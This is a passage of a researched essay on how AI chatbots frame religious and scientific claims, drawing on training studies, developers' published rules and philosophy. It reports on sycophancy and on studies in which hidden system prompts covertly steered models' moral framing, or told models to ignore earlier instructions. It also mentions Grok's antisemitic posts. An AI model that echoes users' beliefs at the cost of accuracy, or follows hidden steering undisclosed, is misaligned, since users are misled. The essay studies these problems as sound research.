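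The writers also made deliberately one-sided answers, so that a reward model could learn what to avoid. Four in-house experts and ten outside annotators scored the answers from 0 to 5, with three to five people rating each one. Answers that averaged at least 3 counted as neutral, and 57% met that threshold. The outside annotators lived in the United States, were paid $49 an hour and had backgrounds in linguistics or a related field. About 80% were women. The paper gives the writers' religions but not the annotators'.

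The researchers started with a model of about 20 billion parameters that already followed instructions. They first trained it on the 132 best answers, then trained a reward model on all 300 and used that to optimise the original model further. In the most successful version, they kept the original parameters fixed and trained only a few million added ones. They also tested a written instruction to answer from a neutral point of view, with and without the training.

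The test used 119 topics in ten question templates, for 1,190 questions. Thirty of the topics were new to the model. Some templates were neutral, while others pressed the model to agree, such as "I support [topic], what about you?" A model judge scored the answers. Its verdicts had matched the annotators' overall rating on 95% of the 300 human-rated examples.

| Version of the model | Neutral: familiar topics | Neutral: new topics | Supporting detail: familiar topics | Supporting detail: new topics |
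|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 39.7% | 43.0% | 56.4% | 54.7% |
| Instruction only | 80.6% | 79.7% | 36.9% | 30.7% |
| Instruction and examples, added parameters | 96.9% | 97.7% | 58.3% | 66.0% |
| Instruction, examples and reward, added parameters | 99.0% | 99.3% | 84.9% | 86.0% |
| Instruction, examples and reward, all parameters | 96.8% | 95.0% | 84.1% | 62.9% |

The instruction alone doubled the share of neutral answers but made them vaguer. Training on examples brought neutrality close to its maximum, so the reward model mainly made answers richer. The best version oversimplified in about 9% of its answers, compared with 31% after training on examples alone. Adjusting every parameter worked less well on new topics, probably because 300 examples are too few to train that many parameters.

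These results show that a small group of writers can change how a model answers hundreds of contested questions, but not that the answers are accurate. Hoffmann and colleagues report that the model still made things up, and they leave open how to choose which perspectives to include.

The researchers left out topics with a scientific consensus, so the model was trained to treat scientific and spiritual arguments equally only on other questions. Whether schools should teach creationism, for example, is a policy question, and an answer can report religious and scientific arguments about it without implying that the Earth may be 6,000 years old. But the trained model handled new topics as well as familiar ones, so it might also present two sides on questions such as the age of the Earth, where doing so would be false balance. The study didn't test this.

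### Agreeing with the user

Fine-tuning can also make a model less neutral and more likely to side with the user's beliefs, which researchers call sycophancy. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) sets three conditions that separate sycophancy from mere politeness or sympathy: the user reveals a belief or preference, the answer shifts towards it, and the shift sacrifices accuracy, independent reasoning or a correction that the user needed.

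Raters' comparisons can encourage this behaviour. A reward model scores an answer together with the question, so a question that begins "As a Christian" can change which answer scores higher. *PARROT* (2025) cites an analysis of about 15,000 comparisons, in which Sharma and colleagues estimated that matching the user's beliefs made an answer about 6% more likely to win. If that means a rise from 50% to 56%, the formula gives a reward gap of about 0.24. This is much smaller than the 0.85 in the invented example, but optimisation could amplify it too. Example answers written by models may also contribute, since Bhatia and colleagues note that these tend to be too agreeable.

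It can be hard to tell sycophancy from a good answer when the subject is religion. A Catholic who asks what a sacrament does probably wants an answer within the Catholic framework, and a model can give one without being inaccurate. But a model that tells a young-earth creationist that the Earth is 6,000 years old is clearly sycophantic, because that contradicts a well-supported fact. Metaphysical questions are harder. If a model tells a Muslim that there is an afterlife and tells an atheist that there isn't, it must have misinformed one of them, even though nobody can show which.

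Researchers can detect such a contradiction by changing only the user's stated belief in a question, a design that *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (2026) describes as common in this field. Subtler cases don't involve a contradiction. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) uses "perspective sycophancy" for answers that excessively mirror a user's worldview, even without endorsing it. For example, a model might discuss every later problem in terms of God's plan because the user once mentioned going to church.

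Existing tests mostly cover other subjects. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) uses one in which the user describes their background and core beliefs, then asks the model to choose between two positions on a question about politics, philosophy or research on language technology. A test for religion would also need to separate claims that call for correction from those on which reasonable people differ. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) has a suitable approach, which labels each of the user's claims by how valid it is, how much is at stake and how open the question is.

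### Hidden instructions

A system prompt can change a model's framing without further training. *Don't Change My View* (Kröger and Barkett, 2025) gives an example about abortion. With the prompt "You are a helpful assistant", a model listed common ground and the main points of disagreement. The researchers then told it that it belonged to a conservative Christian community, and that its faith should influence its answers without being mentioned. The new answer argued in the model's own voice that societies should protect the most vulnerable and make abortion increasingly rare. It did not mention Christianity, so a reader could not tell that a religious instruction had shaped its moral claim.

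Training may affect how easily a prompt can do this. Liu and colleagues told versions of a Llama model to ignore earlier instructions and choose the answer typical of the political party they leaned away from. Versions that were close to neutral after both stages of training switched 58% of the answers that the test tried to change, compared with 14% for versions that had leaned Democratic throughout and 2% for those that had leaned Republican. The experiment concerned party politics, but if religion works similarly, a model trained to be even-handed about it would also be easier to steer with a hidden prompt.

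Kröger and Barkett tested whether an outsider could detect such steering from the answers alone. Their method, adapted from earlier work by Levin and colleagues, requires the auditor to ask the same five open questions several times both before and after the suspected change. One question is about the idea that all religions are different paths to the same truth. Software converts each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, averages the lists for each period and measures how similar the two averages are.

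A model rarely gives the same answer twice, so some difference would arise by chance. The software therefore shuffles the answers to each question between the two periods many times and recalculates the similarity after each shuffle. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles produce averages at least as dissimilar as those of the unshuffled answers, the software reports a change.

For the religious experiment, the researchers combined five neutral prompts with 20 worldviews, including Catholic, Muslim, Hindu, Pagan, atheist and agnostic, and 20 ways of phrasing the instruction. Some phrasings were mild, while one was an instruction to "reinforce the truth claims" of the worldview. The researchers tested 100 pairs of prompts on each of three models. The two prompts were identical in 23 pairs and different in the other 77. The test detected 73 of the 77 changes in GPT-4o, 73 in GPT-4o mini and 76 in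 Claude Sonnet 4, with one false alarm per model.

None of these religious prompts told the model to hide its worldview, which probably made the changes easier to find. But the test did at least as well in a second experiment, whose prompts told models to let a political conspiracy theory influence their answers without mentioning it. The researchers also rewrote Grok 4's long, published system prompt to favour a conservative Christian outlook. The test detected the change in all 37 trials and gave no false positives in 13 controls, but all the trials used the same rewritten prompt.

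The method can detect that answers have changed, but not whether they have become more religious or less accurate. Even correcting or introducing a spelling mistake in a system prompt can trigger a positive result, so a person would still have to read the answers. An auditor who ran the test every week at the 5% threshold would have about a 93% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. A stricter threshold would lower that chance. If a chatbot has had a religious or anti-religious system prompt since its release, the test would find nothing unusual because there are no earlier answers to compare.

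## What the developers' written rules say

Most system prompts are hidden, but developers publish some of their other rules. The most detailed are OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution, and each company uses its own in training. Neither document has a rule on when to attribute a religious claim to believers, as in "Christians believe", so readers have to work out how a model should frame such claims from general rules on evidence, disagreement and honesty.

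### OpenAI's objectivity rule

OpenAI released the first draft of the Model Spec in May 2024. OpenAI's *Large Language Model Spec* explains that the company meant the draft as guidance for the researchers and data labelers who produce human feedback for training. OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec* lists the draft's default behaviours, including "Assume an objective point of view" and "Don't try to change anyone's mind".

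These two defaults conflict when a user is wrong about a fact. The draft's example was a user who insists that the Earth is flat. In the preferred reply, the model said that the scientific consensus is that the Earth is round. When the user repeated the claim, the model answered that everyone is entitled to their own beliefs. Chatbots now answer questions about the resurrection in roughly this way, but few people would want such a weak answer about the shape of the Earth.

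OpenAI's rules later became firmer about facts. In the version of 27 October 2025, the model should emphasise "positions with the strongest scientific support" on factual questions such as "Is the Earth flat?" (OpenAI, 2025). On matters of taste, such as anchovy ice cream, it should simply chat. On moral questions, such as whether euthanasia should be legal, it should usually describe laws, norms and cultural views without taking a stance. But it should say clearly that genocide and slavery are wrong, which Wikipedia's policy would not allow an article to do.

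OpenAI says that when a topic has several perspectives, the model should describe the significant ones fairly, give the strongest arguments for each, and allocate attention "proportionately to their level of acceptance and evidential support". It doesn't specify whose acceptance counts. Wikipedia's editors go by reliable published sources, but a model could instead go by the general public's views, and on religion the two can differ greatly. OpenAI also warns against false neutrality where there is no valid opposing view. In such cases the model may explain that a theory has no supporting evidence, but it should not condemn the theory wholesale or try to persuade the user.

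OpenAI mentions religion once in this rule, when it asks the model to present "less mainstream" cultural, religious or political traditions with respect and proper context. The religions this covers presumably vary by country, since Christianity is mainstream in Brazil but not in Japan. The nearest example concerns the jirga, a council of elders in parts of Afghanistan and Pakistan. The preferred answer explains why communities value jirgas and mentions that some of their rulings have drawn criticism on human-rights grounds. OpenAI rejects an answer that recommends replacing jirgas with modern courts.

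OpenAI gives the objectivity rule "user" authority, which makes it a default that users, and developers who build apps on the model, can override, but only explicitly. A user could do so by writing "Answer as a Catholic theologian would", but not just by mentioning that they go to Mass. Hints in the conversation can override weaker defaults, called guidelines.

Developers' instructions outrank users' instructions. In one of OpenAI's examples, a developer tells the model to oppose affirmative action, and the model argues against it in its own voice. OpenAI acknowledges that the user may not know about the instruction. A developer could presumably also have the model take a side on Calvinism or atheism. OpenAI is stricter about ChatGPT itself, which third parties must not customise in ways that introduce biases or omissions that would undermine users' ability to form informed opinions.

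OpenAI also says the model must never steer users in pursuit of its own agenda, and it counts "selective emphasis or omission of certain viewpoints" as a form of steering. It is unclear whether an answer about grief that ignores religion would break this rule if the model had no agenda and left religion out only because its training made secular answers more likely.

OpenAI has revised the document several times since. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), the version of 18 August 2026 clarified how a model should handle false or unsupported premises. This is delicate for religion because a question such as "Why did God make the Earth 6,000 years ago?" contains both a date that geology contradicts and a metaphysical claim. A model that treated both as unsupported premises would correct the user about God as well as the date.

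On 29 October 2026, OpenAI reorganised the Model Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgment in situations their instructions don't address. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) compares the old and new versions and finds them similar in philosophy and practice. Users can still explicitly override user-level rules.

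Objectivity remains one of the stronger defaults. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that users and developers can ask for a particular perspective, but that the model should not infer such a wish merely from what it thinks they want to hear. The new version also has a section on how conversations and memories should inform the model's understanding of what people want, which could be hard to reconcile with this instruction against sycophancy. If a model's memory includes the fact that a user leads a Bible study, it can reasonably assume that a question about Job is about the biblical book, but assuming that the user wants it to assert that God spoke to Job would go too far.

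### Anthropic's constitution

Anthropic relies less on fixed rules. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) argues that rules are predictable but can fail in situations nobody foresaw, and that training on a narrow rule can change a model's character more broadly. For example, a model trained to always recommend professional help when a user discusses emotions, even when this doesn't help, might learn that it cares more about protecting itself from blame than about the person it is talking to. Most of the constitution therefore explains what Claude should consider and leaves the decision to the model.

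On contested questions, Askell and colleagues want Claude to be even-handed, as most professionals who deal with the public are. It should give balanced information, prefer neutral terms to loaded ones and generally not volunteer its opinions on divisive political issues. It should also be able to make a good case for views it does not share. Where the evidence is clear, though, Claude should say so plainly, even if some people won't welcome it. This is close to OpenAI's rule, but OpenAI first sorts questions into types, while Anthropic puts more weight on the strength of the evidence.

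The constitution also allows Claude to answer questions within the framework of a practice. If somebody asks what a tarot card means, Claude can explain the meaning without discussing whether tarot predicts anything. Askell and colleagues don't regard this as deceptive, because the context makes clear that Claude is describing the practice, and the user can still ask whether tarot works. They advise more care where an answer could lead to harm, as with alternative medicine. The reasoning about tarot applies equally well to a question about what a sacrament does.

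Mowshowitz's *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework* quotes Anthropic's argument that honesty is even more crucial for Claude than for a person because of Claude's position and influence in society. A chatbot that asserted the resurrection would be speaking to people of every religion and none, unlike a priest in the pulpit, whose congregation knows the priest's role.

Anthropic also publishes the system prompts for its Claude app. Prompts from late 2025 came closer than the constitution to a rule on attribution. If a user asked for an argument for a position, Claude was to present it as the case the position's defenders would make, and to end with opposing views or factual disputes. This applied to empirical positions as well as political and ethical ones. If Claude had followed this literally, it would have attributed the case for an old Earth to geologists and then added objections,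 which would be false balance.

The constitution covers only Anthropic's mainline, general-access models. Askell and colleagues note that some models for specialised uses don't fully fit it, so these might handle religion differently.

### Google, Meta and xAI

Other large developers publish less. Google's policy guidelines for its Gemini app mostly list harmful outputs to avoid. In describing its general approach, Google adds that Gemini should offer a range of views on contested topics unless the user asks for a particular one. Meta does not appear to publish a comparable document, but when it released its Llama 4 models in April 2025, it said it wanted them to be able to articulate both sides of a contentious issue. Neither statement is detailed enough to show whether the age of the Earth counts as contested.

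xAI began publishing Grok's system prompts in May 2025, after an unauthorised change to one of them made Grok bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated replies. An early published version described Grok as extremely sceptical and told it not to defer blindly to mainstream authority or the media. In July 2025, another version told it not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. xAI removed that line within days, after Grok posted antisemitic messages.

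An instruction to distrust mainstream authority could affect answers about science more than answers about religion. Most people accept the Earth's age on the authority of geologists because they haven't measured it themselves. A model that took the instruction too far might attribute or hedge claims that it would otherwise state as fact. Published prompts let outsiders check whether an odd reply, such as Grok's about the "fake gods", followed from a written instruction, but they don't show what training contributed.

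### Four questions

David Wingate and his colleagues, who audit models for omissive bias, found in May 2026 that developers' documents hardly mention religion. This is true of OpenAI's objectivity rule, which refers to religious traditions once and has no example about God, scripture or prayer. Tarot is closer to religion than any of OpenAI's examples, but it isn't usually considered one. The general rules still apply to religious questions, and four short prompts show to what extent.

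**"How old is the Earth?"** Both companies' rules favour a plain answer of about 4.5 billion years, because the question is factual, the evidence is clear and no comparably reliable source disagrees. A model could go wrong if it took OpenAI's reference to a view's "level of acceptance" to mean acceptance among the public. In a 2024 Gallup poll, 37% of Americans said that God created humans in their present form within roughly the last 10,000 years. The poll question was about humans, not the Earth, but the result shows how popular a view can be without support from the evidence. OpenAI's emphasis on scientific support for factual questions should prevent a model from giving young-earth creationism space in proportion to its popularity.

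The two companies differ more when a developer gives the model its own instructions. Suppose a creationist ministry builds a chatbot and instructs it to give the Earth's age as 6,000 years. OpenAI allows developers to override both the objectivity rule and the rule against lying, because both have user-level authority. A developer who used the model to mislead people might still violate the company's separate usage policies. Askell and colleagues place honesty among Claude's ethical commitments, which generally take priority over helpfulness to the companies that deploy it. Claude could probably present 6,000 years as the ministry's teaching, but if a user sincerely asks how old the Earth is, it should not give that as the answer.

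**"Does God exist?"** This question falls outside the types OpenAI lists, which are factual questions, matters of taste and moral questions. The instruction for topics with several perspectives fits it better. Under that instruction, a model would attribute theism, atheism and agnosticism to the people who hold them and give the best arguments for each. If the model instead treated the question as factual, it would look for the position with the most scientific support and might reply that there is no scientific evidence for God. That would wrongly suggest that science has tested the claim and found it false.

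OpenAI's rule is much less clear about how much attention each view should get. The Pew Research Center estimates that about 76% of the world's people identified with a religion in 2020. In the 2020 PhilPapers survey, 67% of philosophers accepted or leaned towards atheism and 19% towards theism, although most specialists in the philosophy of religion lean towards theism. A model could therefore give most of its answer to either side and still arguably follow the rule. The rule does not require equal space, though that would be easier to defend.

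Some users will press for a yes or no. In OpenAI's example, a user demands that the model pick a side in a debate, and the model flips an imaginary coin. That might be fine in a game, but someone losing their faith would probably find it insulting. Under Anthropic's approach, Claude could decline to give an opinion, as a doctor or teacher might with a member of the public, and still discuss the arguments at length.

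**"What does this verse require of me?"** This is the clearest case for answering within a framework. Anthropic's reasoning about tarot means that Claude can simply explain the requirement. OpenAI's objectivity rule has no equivalent passage, but the question is about what a text requires of someone who follows it, so a model that began by saying that not everyone accepts the Bible would be answering a different question.

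Choosing the framework is difficult. "Remember the sabbath day, to keep it holy" requires an Orthodox Jew to stop many kinds of work from sunset on Friday. Seventh-day Adventists, who are Christians, also keep the sabbath on Saturday. Most other Christians worship on Sunday, and many of them don't think the commandment's rules on rest bind them. If the user hasn't named a tradition, the model has to ask, infer one from the conversation or set out several readings. OpenAI's 2026 section on context seems to permit the inference, since the model would be working out what the user is asking, not what the user would like to hear.

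A religious ruling can also matter as much to the user as legal advice. OpenAI tells models not to give definitive advice on sensitive or important topics when a licensed professional would be the best person to give it, and lists law, medicine and finance as examples. It leaves the model to judge whether to refer a Muslim with diabetes to an imam as well as a doctor before the Ramadan fast. The constitution's warning about harm applies here too. The Letter of James tells the sick to call the church elders to pray over them and anoint them with oil. Claude could explain this without suggesting that prayer can replace treatment.

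**"God speaks to me"** could be an ordinary description of prayer. In *When God Talks Back* (2012), the anthropologist Tanya Luhrmann describes American evangelicals who learn, with practice, to recognise some of their thoughts as God's voice. The same words could also come from someone with psychosis who hears a voice giving orders.

OpenAI has a rule for the second possibility. The model should respond sympathetically to what a user feels but not endorse or build on an "ungrounded belief" that could cause distress, and it should watch for signs of delusion or mania. No user or developer can override this root-level rule. OpenAI doesn't define "ungrounded", and its examples are not religious. In one, a user believes that newscasters can read their thoughts. In another, a user who has not slept for two nights feels close to "universal truths" and wants to fly to Iceland the next day.

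The Iceland example is about behaviour, because the lack of sleep and the sudden trip would be worrying whatever the user believed. A model that followed it would respond calmly to "God speaks to me" and look for danger signs such as sleeplessness, fear or commands to hurt somebody. In the newscaster example, the user shows no distress, but the preferred reply still addresses the belief itself, suggesting that people can find meaning in coincidences and asking about times when the newscasters said nothing relevant. A similar reply to a churchgoer would treat ordinary prayer as a possible symptom.

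OpenAI's rule lacks an exception that psychiatrists use. The American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual does not count a belief as a delusion if other members of the person's culture or subculture ordinarily accept it, and gives articles of religious faith as the example. The exception is imperfect, since it favours established religions over new ones and a religious person can also be psychotic. But adding this exception to OpenAI's rule would stop a model from treating a belief as ungrounded merely because nobody can verify it.

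In its published prompts from 2025, Anthropic told Claude to look for symptoms such as mania, psychosis or a loss of contact with reality, to avoid reinforcing the beliefs involved, and to share its concerns openly. Askell and colleagues add that Claude should care about a user's long-term flourishing without being paternalistic or dishonest. On either company's rules, a model should neither confirm nor deny that God is speaking to the user, because either answer would plainly assert a metaphysical claim. It could instead ask what the user hears and how they feel about it, which would help to tell the two situations apart.

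### Who writes the rules

A few people at each company decide what these documents contain. The constitution names Amanda Askell and Joe Carlsmith as its lead authors and also credits Chris Olah, Jared Kaplan, Holden Karnofsky and "several Claude models". Askell and colleagues thank external reviewers at the front of the document but don't mention there whether any represented a religious community. OpenAI writes the Model Spec and sets its boundaries, and the public versions name no individual authors.

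In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, OpenAI explains why its models follow a chain of command instead of their own idea of what benefits humanity. If OpenAI trained them to obey only the instructions it considered good for society, it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level", which it is wary of doing. The chain of command avoids only some of these judgments. Someone still has to decide that the question of whether slavery is wrong has a right answer, that the same question about euthanasia doesn't, and that the age of the Earth is a factual question.

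OpenAI has asked the public for help, in a programme it calls collective alignment. In early 2025, it described pilot studies in which about 1,000 people reviewed model behaviour and proposed rules. It acknowledged that the studies did not yet reflect broad perspectives, but said that they had led to some changes. In August 2025, it reported on a survey in which just over 1,000 people in several countries ranked alternative answers to prompts on which people's values differ. OpenAI found that their rankings largely agreed with the answers the Model Spec would favour. In the release notes for the September 2025 version, OpenAI credits this process with "several other improvements" but does not list them.

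A sample of a thousand people can show what most people prefer, but it would include too few members of most religions to represent them. By Pew's estimates for 2020, a sample that matched the world's population would include about 150 Hindus, 40 Buddhists and two Jews. Ranking answers also measures what people like, which is a poor guide to how a model should describe a faith that few of them know. A Sikh theologian would judge whether an answer describes Sikh teaching correctly better than a hundred randomly chosen people would.

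The US government also has some influence as a customer. In July 2025, President Donald Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. The first, "truth-seeking", requires models to be truthful about facts, prioritise historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The second, "ideological neutrality", bars developers from intentionally building partisan or ideological judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. In December 2025, the Office of Management and Budget issued guidance giving agencies until March 2026 to update their procurement policies.

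The order was a response to what the administration calls "woke AI", and its examples of bias concern race and sex, but its principles could apply to religion too. The truth-seeking principle supports a plain answer about the age of the Earth. If officials regarded Christianity or atheism as an ideology, the neutrality principle might forbid a hidden instruction to favour it, but would allow one that users could read. That would be stricter than OpenAI's rules, which let a developer give such an instruction without telling users. But the order covers only what federal agencies buy, so it doesn't directly restrict a church's app or the public version of ChatGPT.

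### Whether models follow them

Both companies admit that their models do not fully follow these documents. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* describes a set of difficult prompts, written by models and reviewed by experts, that the company began using in early 2025 to test how well its models follow each principle. Outsiders also have reason to want their own tests.

*SpecEval* (2025), an early attempt at an independent check, split developers' published documents into more than 100 separate statements about behaviour. For each statement, software generated test prompts, collected models' answers and asked a model judge whether the answers complied. The study covered 16 models from six developers. It focused particularly on whether a company's models followed the company's own rules when another of its models was the judge. This is a lenient test, because the judge may miss the same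 failures as the model it is scoring.

Even so, the models often failed to meet it, and *SpecEval* found gaps in compliance of up to 20%. Some of these failures may be the judges' mistakes, since a general instruction such as "be objective" can be interpreted in many ways. The models are also from 2025 or earlier, so the figure is weak evidence about current ones. Running the same test on newer models would not reveal much about how they handle religion either, because the software builds its prompts from the developers' statements, very few of which mention religion.

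## Whether religion and science should be framed differently

A developer's rules could be bad even if a model follows them perfectly. Whether a chatbot should state scientific findings as fact and religious claims as belief is a philosophical question. People argued about versions of this question in relation to newspapers, schools and courts long before chatbots existed.

### False balance

The simplest defence of stating science as fact and religion as belief is that scientists can agree on results whatever their religion, while religions still disagree with one another. Geologists of any religion or none can date the same meteorite and get about the same answer. But Christians hold that Jesus died on the cross, while most Muslims, following the Qur'an, hold that he did not. A chatbot that stated every religion's teachings as fact would contradict itself. Attributing well-established science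 to scientists for the sake of equal treatment would create false balance.

False balance can mislead people about expert consensus even when they know how many experts take each side. Koehler (2016), in *Can Journalistic “False Balance” Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?*, gave participants a table of how many experts on a panel took each side. Depending on the experiment, the experts were film critics judging a film or economists judging a statement about the economy. Some participants also read one comment from each side, knowing that the comments had been chosen to represent opposite sides. These participants' ratings distinguished less clearly between issues with a strong consensus and issues without one. They were also less likely to think that experts agreed enough on the high-consensus issues to guide government policy. One of several explanations Koehler suggests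 is that people give a dissenter's comment too much weight even when they know why it was included.

Northwestern's *False balance in news coverage of climate change makes it harder* (2022) describes similar effects in reporting on climate change. According to Northwestern, participants gave less weight to climate change deniers after reading a statement that emphasised the expert consensus. This is compatible with Koehler's results, because a clear statement of the consensus can reduce the distortion without removing it. So a chatbot that gave one paragraph to geologists and one to young-earth creationists could still mislead readers, even if it added that almost no geologists accept a young Earth.

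*Robust for the Wrong Reasons* (2026) found that none of three models introduced false balance when users voiced scepticism about science. A Llama model instead used nearly three times as much language asserting a consensus.

The argument from false balance works only where experts have converged on what the evidence shows. They have not converged on whether God exists, so presenting several views on that question is not false balance. Disagreement among religions shows that many religious claims must be false, but it doesn't establish atheism, which is one more position in the same disagreement.

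### Belief without evidence

Some critics think that the usual pattern tacitly assumes that a belief is respectable only if evidence supports it. Alvin Plantinga, an American Christian philosopher, rejects this assumption in *Is Belief in God Properly Basic?* (1981). People hold many beliefs without inferring them from others, as they normally do when they remember eating breakfast or see that a friend is angry. Plantinga calls such beliefs basic, and *properly* basic if the person is entitled to hold them without inference.

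Under a view that Plantinga calls classical foundationalism, very few beliefs are properly basic, meaning rational to hold without evidence from other beliefs. In the modern version, a properly basic belief must be self-evident, like 2 + 1 = 3, or incorrigible, meaning that the person cannot be wrong about it, like being in pain. Belief in God is neither, so it would need evidence. Plantinga replies that this criterion does not meet its own standard, because it is neither self-evident nor incorrigible, and nobody has derived it from beliefs that are. It would also exclude memory beliefs, such as the belief that one had breakfast.

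Plantinga then argues that belief in God can be properly basic. Someone might look at the night sky and find themselves believing that God made it, or do something wrong and feel that God disapproves. He holds that these experiences justify the belief roughly as seeing a tree justifies believing it is there.

Plantinga considers the objection that people could defend any belief this way, even belief in the Great Pumpkin, which supposedly returns every Halloween. He answers that rejecting one criterion does not commit anybody to accepting every belief. He says people should start from clear examples of properly basic beliefs and work out a criterion from those, and that Christians may use their own examples even if atheists disagree. He adds that God may have given people a natural tendency to see his hand in the world, while nobody has such a tendency to believe in the Great Pumpkin.

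This reply deals with the Great Pumpkin but not with other religions. Muslims and Hindus have their own communities and religious experiences, so they could defend incompatible beliefs in the same way. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reformed Epistemology*, on the school of thought Plantinga helped found, still lists the Great Pumpkin among the main objections. Plantinga can accept that people of different religions are all rational, since rational people can disagree, but a chatbot can't assert all their beliefs without contradicting itself.

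Plantinga's argument is also about what a believer is entitled to believe because of experiences that a reader of the chatbot's answer may never have had. It therefore gives a chatbot no reason to state that God exists, though it does give a reason not to call belief in God irrational for lack of evidence, since that takes a side in an unresolved philosophical dispute.

Other critics doubt that secular language is neutral. The anthropologist Talal Asad argued in *Genealogies of Religion* (1993) that the modern idea of religion as mainly a matter of belief grew out of the history of Christianity in Europe. If Asad is right, phrases like "Hindus believe" and "Jews believe" make these traditions look more like Christianity than they are, because practice may matter more in them than belief. *Justice After Identity* (2026) raises the related worry that a language model that seems impartial may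 only be averaging the opinions in its training text, or reproducing the standpoint of the institutions that dominate that text.

These points support attributing religious claims better, as in "observant Jews do not work on the sabbath", more than stating them as fact, since devotional language also has a history.

### Separate domains

In *Nonoverlapping Magisteria*, the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould (1997) argues that science and religion do not compete because they answer different questions. Science covers what the universe is made of and how it works, while religion covers moral value and the meaning of life. Gould calls each domain a "magisterium", the Catholic Church's word for teaching authority. On this view, framing religion differently from science does not insult religion.

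Gould's main example is Catholic teaching on evolution. In 1950, Pope Pius XII allowed Catholics to consider whether the human body had evolved, provided they accepted that God creates each soul directly. In 1996, John Paul II went further, saying the evidence for evolution had become much stronger. Gould, an agnostic, suspected that there are no souls but held that science could neither prove nor disprove them. He thought the separation also limits scientists, because knowing how nature works gives them no special insight into morality.

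The same example shows where the separation fails. Pius also rejected the idea that humans descend from a population instead of a single Adam, because it seemed incompatible with original sin. Gould admitted that if Pius meant this literally, Pius was letting religion dictate a factual conclusion. The Secular Humanist Bulletin's *Supernatural Selection* objects more generally that religions have long made claims about the origins of the Earth and humankind, and that removing such claims is a recent redefinition of religion. Gould's principle therefore seems more like a proposal for what religions should claim than a description of what they do claim. A chatbot that adopted it would contradict many believers about what their own religion covers.

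Language models already treat the spiritual as a separate domain in some ways. Guan gave six models meaningless but profound-sounding statements and varied who had supposedly made them. People in an earlier study across 24 countries had found such statements more credible from a scientist than from a spiritual guru. The models mostly rated the statements as more credible from a spiritual leader, but most of them rated the scientist higher once Guan reworded the statements in physics terms.

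In another of Guan's experiments, one fictional villager had correctly forecast the river level in 18 of 20 weeks, and another in only 10. Both then offered explanations for events such as a recurring fever. When the explanation was a hidden natural cause, such as conditions in the goat pens, five of the six models gave the better forecaster's explanation 18 to 30 points more credence on a 100-point scale. When the explanation was a spirit, the difference was at most 6 points.

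These models judged spiritual explanations, although Gould recommended leaving questions about souls alone. They gave the spirit explanations an average credence of 7 or less out of 100 before either villager had endorsed them. Gould would probably have agreed with the low scores, because the cause of a fever is a factual question.

### Public reason

In *The Idea of Public Reason Revisited*, the philosopher John Rawls (1997) asks how citizens who disagree about religion can justify laws to one another. He answers that on fundamental political questions, officials should give reasons that other citizens, as free and equal people, could reasonably accept. He calls this public reason. "The Bible forbids it" would not be enough to justify a law, because many citizens do not accept the Bible's authority.

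Rawls distinguishes public reason from secular reason. He classes both religions and non-religious moral philosophies as comprehensive doctrines. A law justified only by a philosopher's ideal of the good life therefore fails the standard of public reason, for the same reason as one that rests on scripture. A chatbot that followed this idea would attribute the claims of utilitarians and Stoics as carefully as those of Christians.

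Rawls lets citizens bring religion into political debate at any time, provided they give public reasons in due course. He thinks the American abolitionists and the civil rights movement met this condition, because their religious doctrines supported basic constitutional values.

Religious critics reply that this burdens believers more than other people. The philosopher Nicholas Wolterstorff argued that many believers consider it a religious duty to base their decisions about justice on their faith, so a rule against doing so is hardly neutral. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Religion and Political Theory* describes New Traditionalists, who think that religious orthodoxy and liberal democracy are fundamentally incompatible. Ryan (2014), in *Stout, Rawls, and the idea of public reason*, defends Rawls against the charge of unequal burdens. Ryan argues that Rawls's idea depends on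 a rich culture in which people can put forward every kind of reasoning, although it is often taken for a ban on religious reasoning outside church and home.

A chatbot probably belongs to that wider culture. Rawls applies public reason to judges, officials and candidates for office, and explicitly excludes churches, universities and "media of any kind". *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (2025) argues that the abstract principles of state neutrality also apply to private actors such as AI developers. This is plausible if one model answers a large share of a country's questions, because its framing could then have something like official authority. It is even more plausible for a chatbot that a government agency uses to explain the law. But most questions about prayer, scripture or grief have nothing to do with justifying laws, so Rawls's theory gives a chatbot no reason to keep religion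 out of its answers to them.

Rawls also describes "conjecture", a form of argument that would suit a chatbot. The speaker reasons from other people's beliefs to show them that they can accept a shared political principle. For example, a non-Christian might argue that Christian doctrine supports religious toleration. The speaker must be sincere and say openly that they do not assert the premises. Answers within a framework are similar, but they often lack this disclosure.

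### Framing each claim separately

A chatbot could also ignore whether a claim comes from religion or science, and frame it according to the evidence and the question asked. To do this well, it has to distinguish what scientists have found from what their methods don't consider.

Scientists normally practise methodological naturalism, which means they look only for natural causes. A seismologist explains an earthquake by the movement of rock along a fault and does not consider whether God was angry. Religious and non-religious seismologists work the same way. Metaphysical naturalism is the stronger claim that nothing supernatural exists. It does not follow from the method, because looking only for natural causes can't show that there are no supernatural ones.

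A better argument for metaphysical naturalism comes from the history of science. People once explained lightning, disease and the variety of species by supernatural causes, and natural explanations replaced these one after another. This record may be evidence that there are no supernatural causes. But the argument is a philosophical one about science, and a chatbot should present it that way.

Methodological naturalism still allows some religious claims to be tested. In 2006, the cardiologist Herbert Benson and colleagues published a trial of prayer for 1,802 heart-bypass patients. Among patients who did not know whether anyone was praying for them, 52% of those prayed for had complications, compared with 51% of those not prayed for. A chatbot can state this result as fact, but it should not conclude that God never answers prayers, because many believers do not expect God to act predictably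 in a trial.

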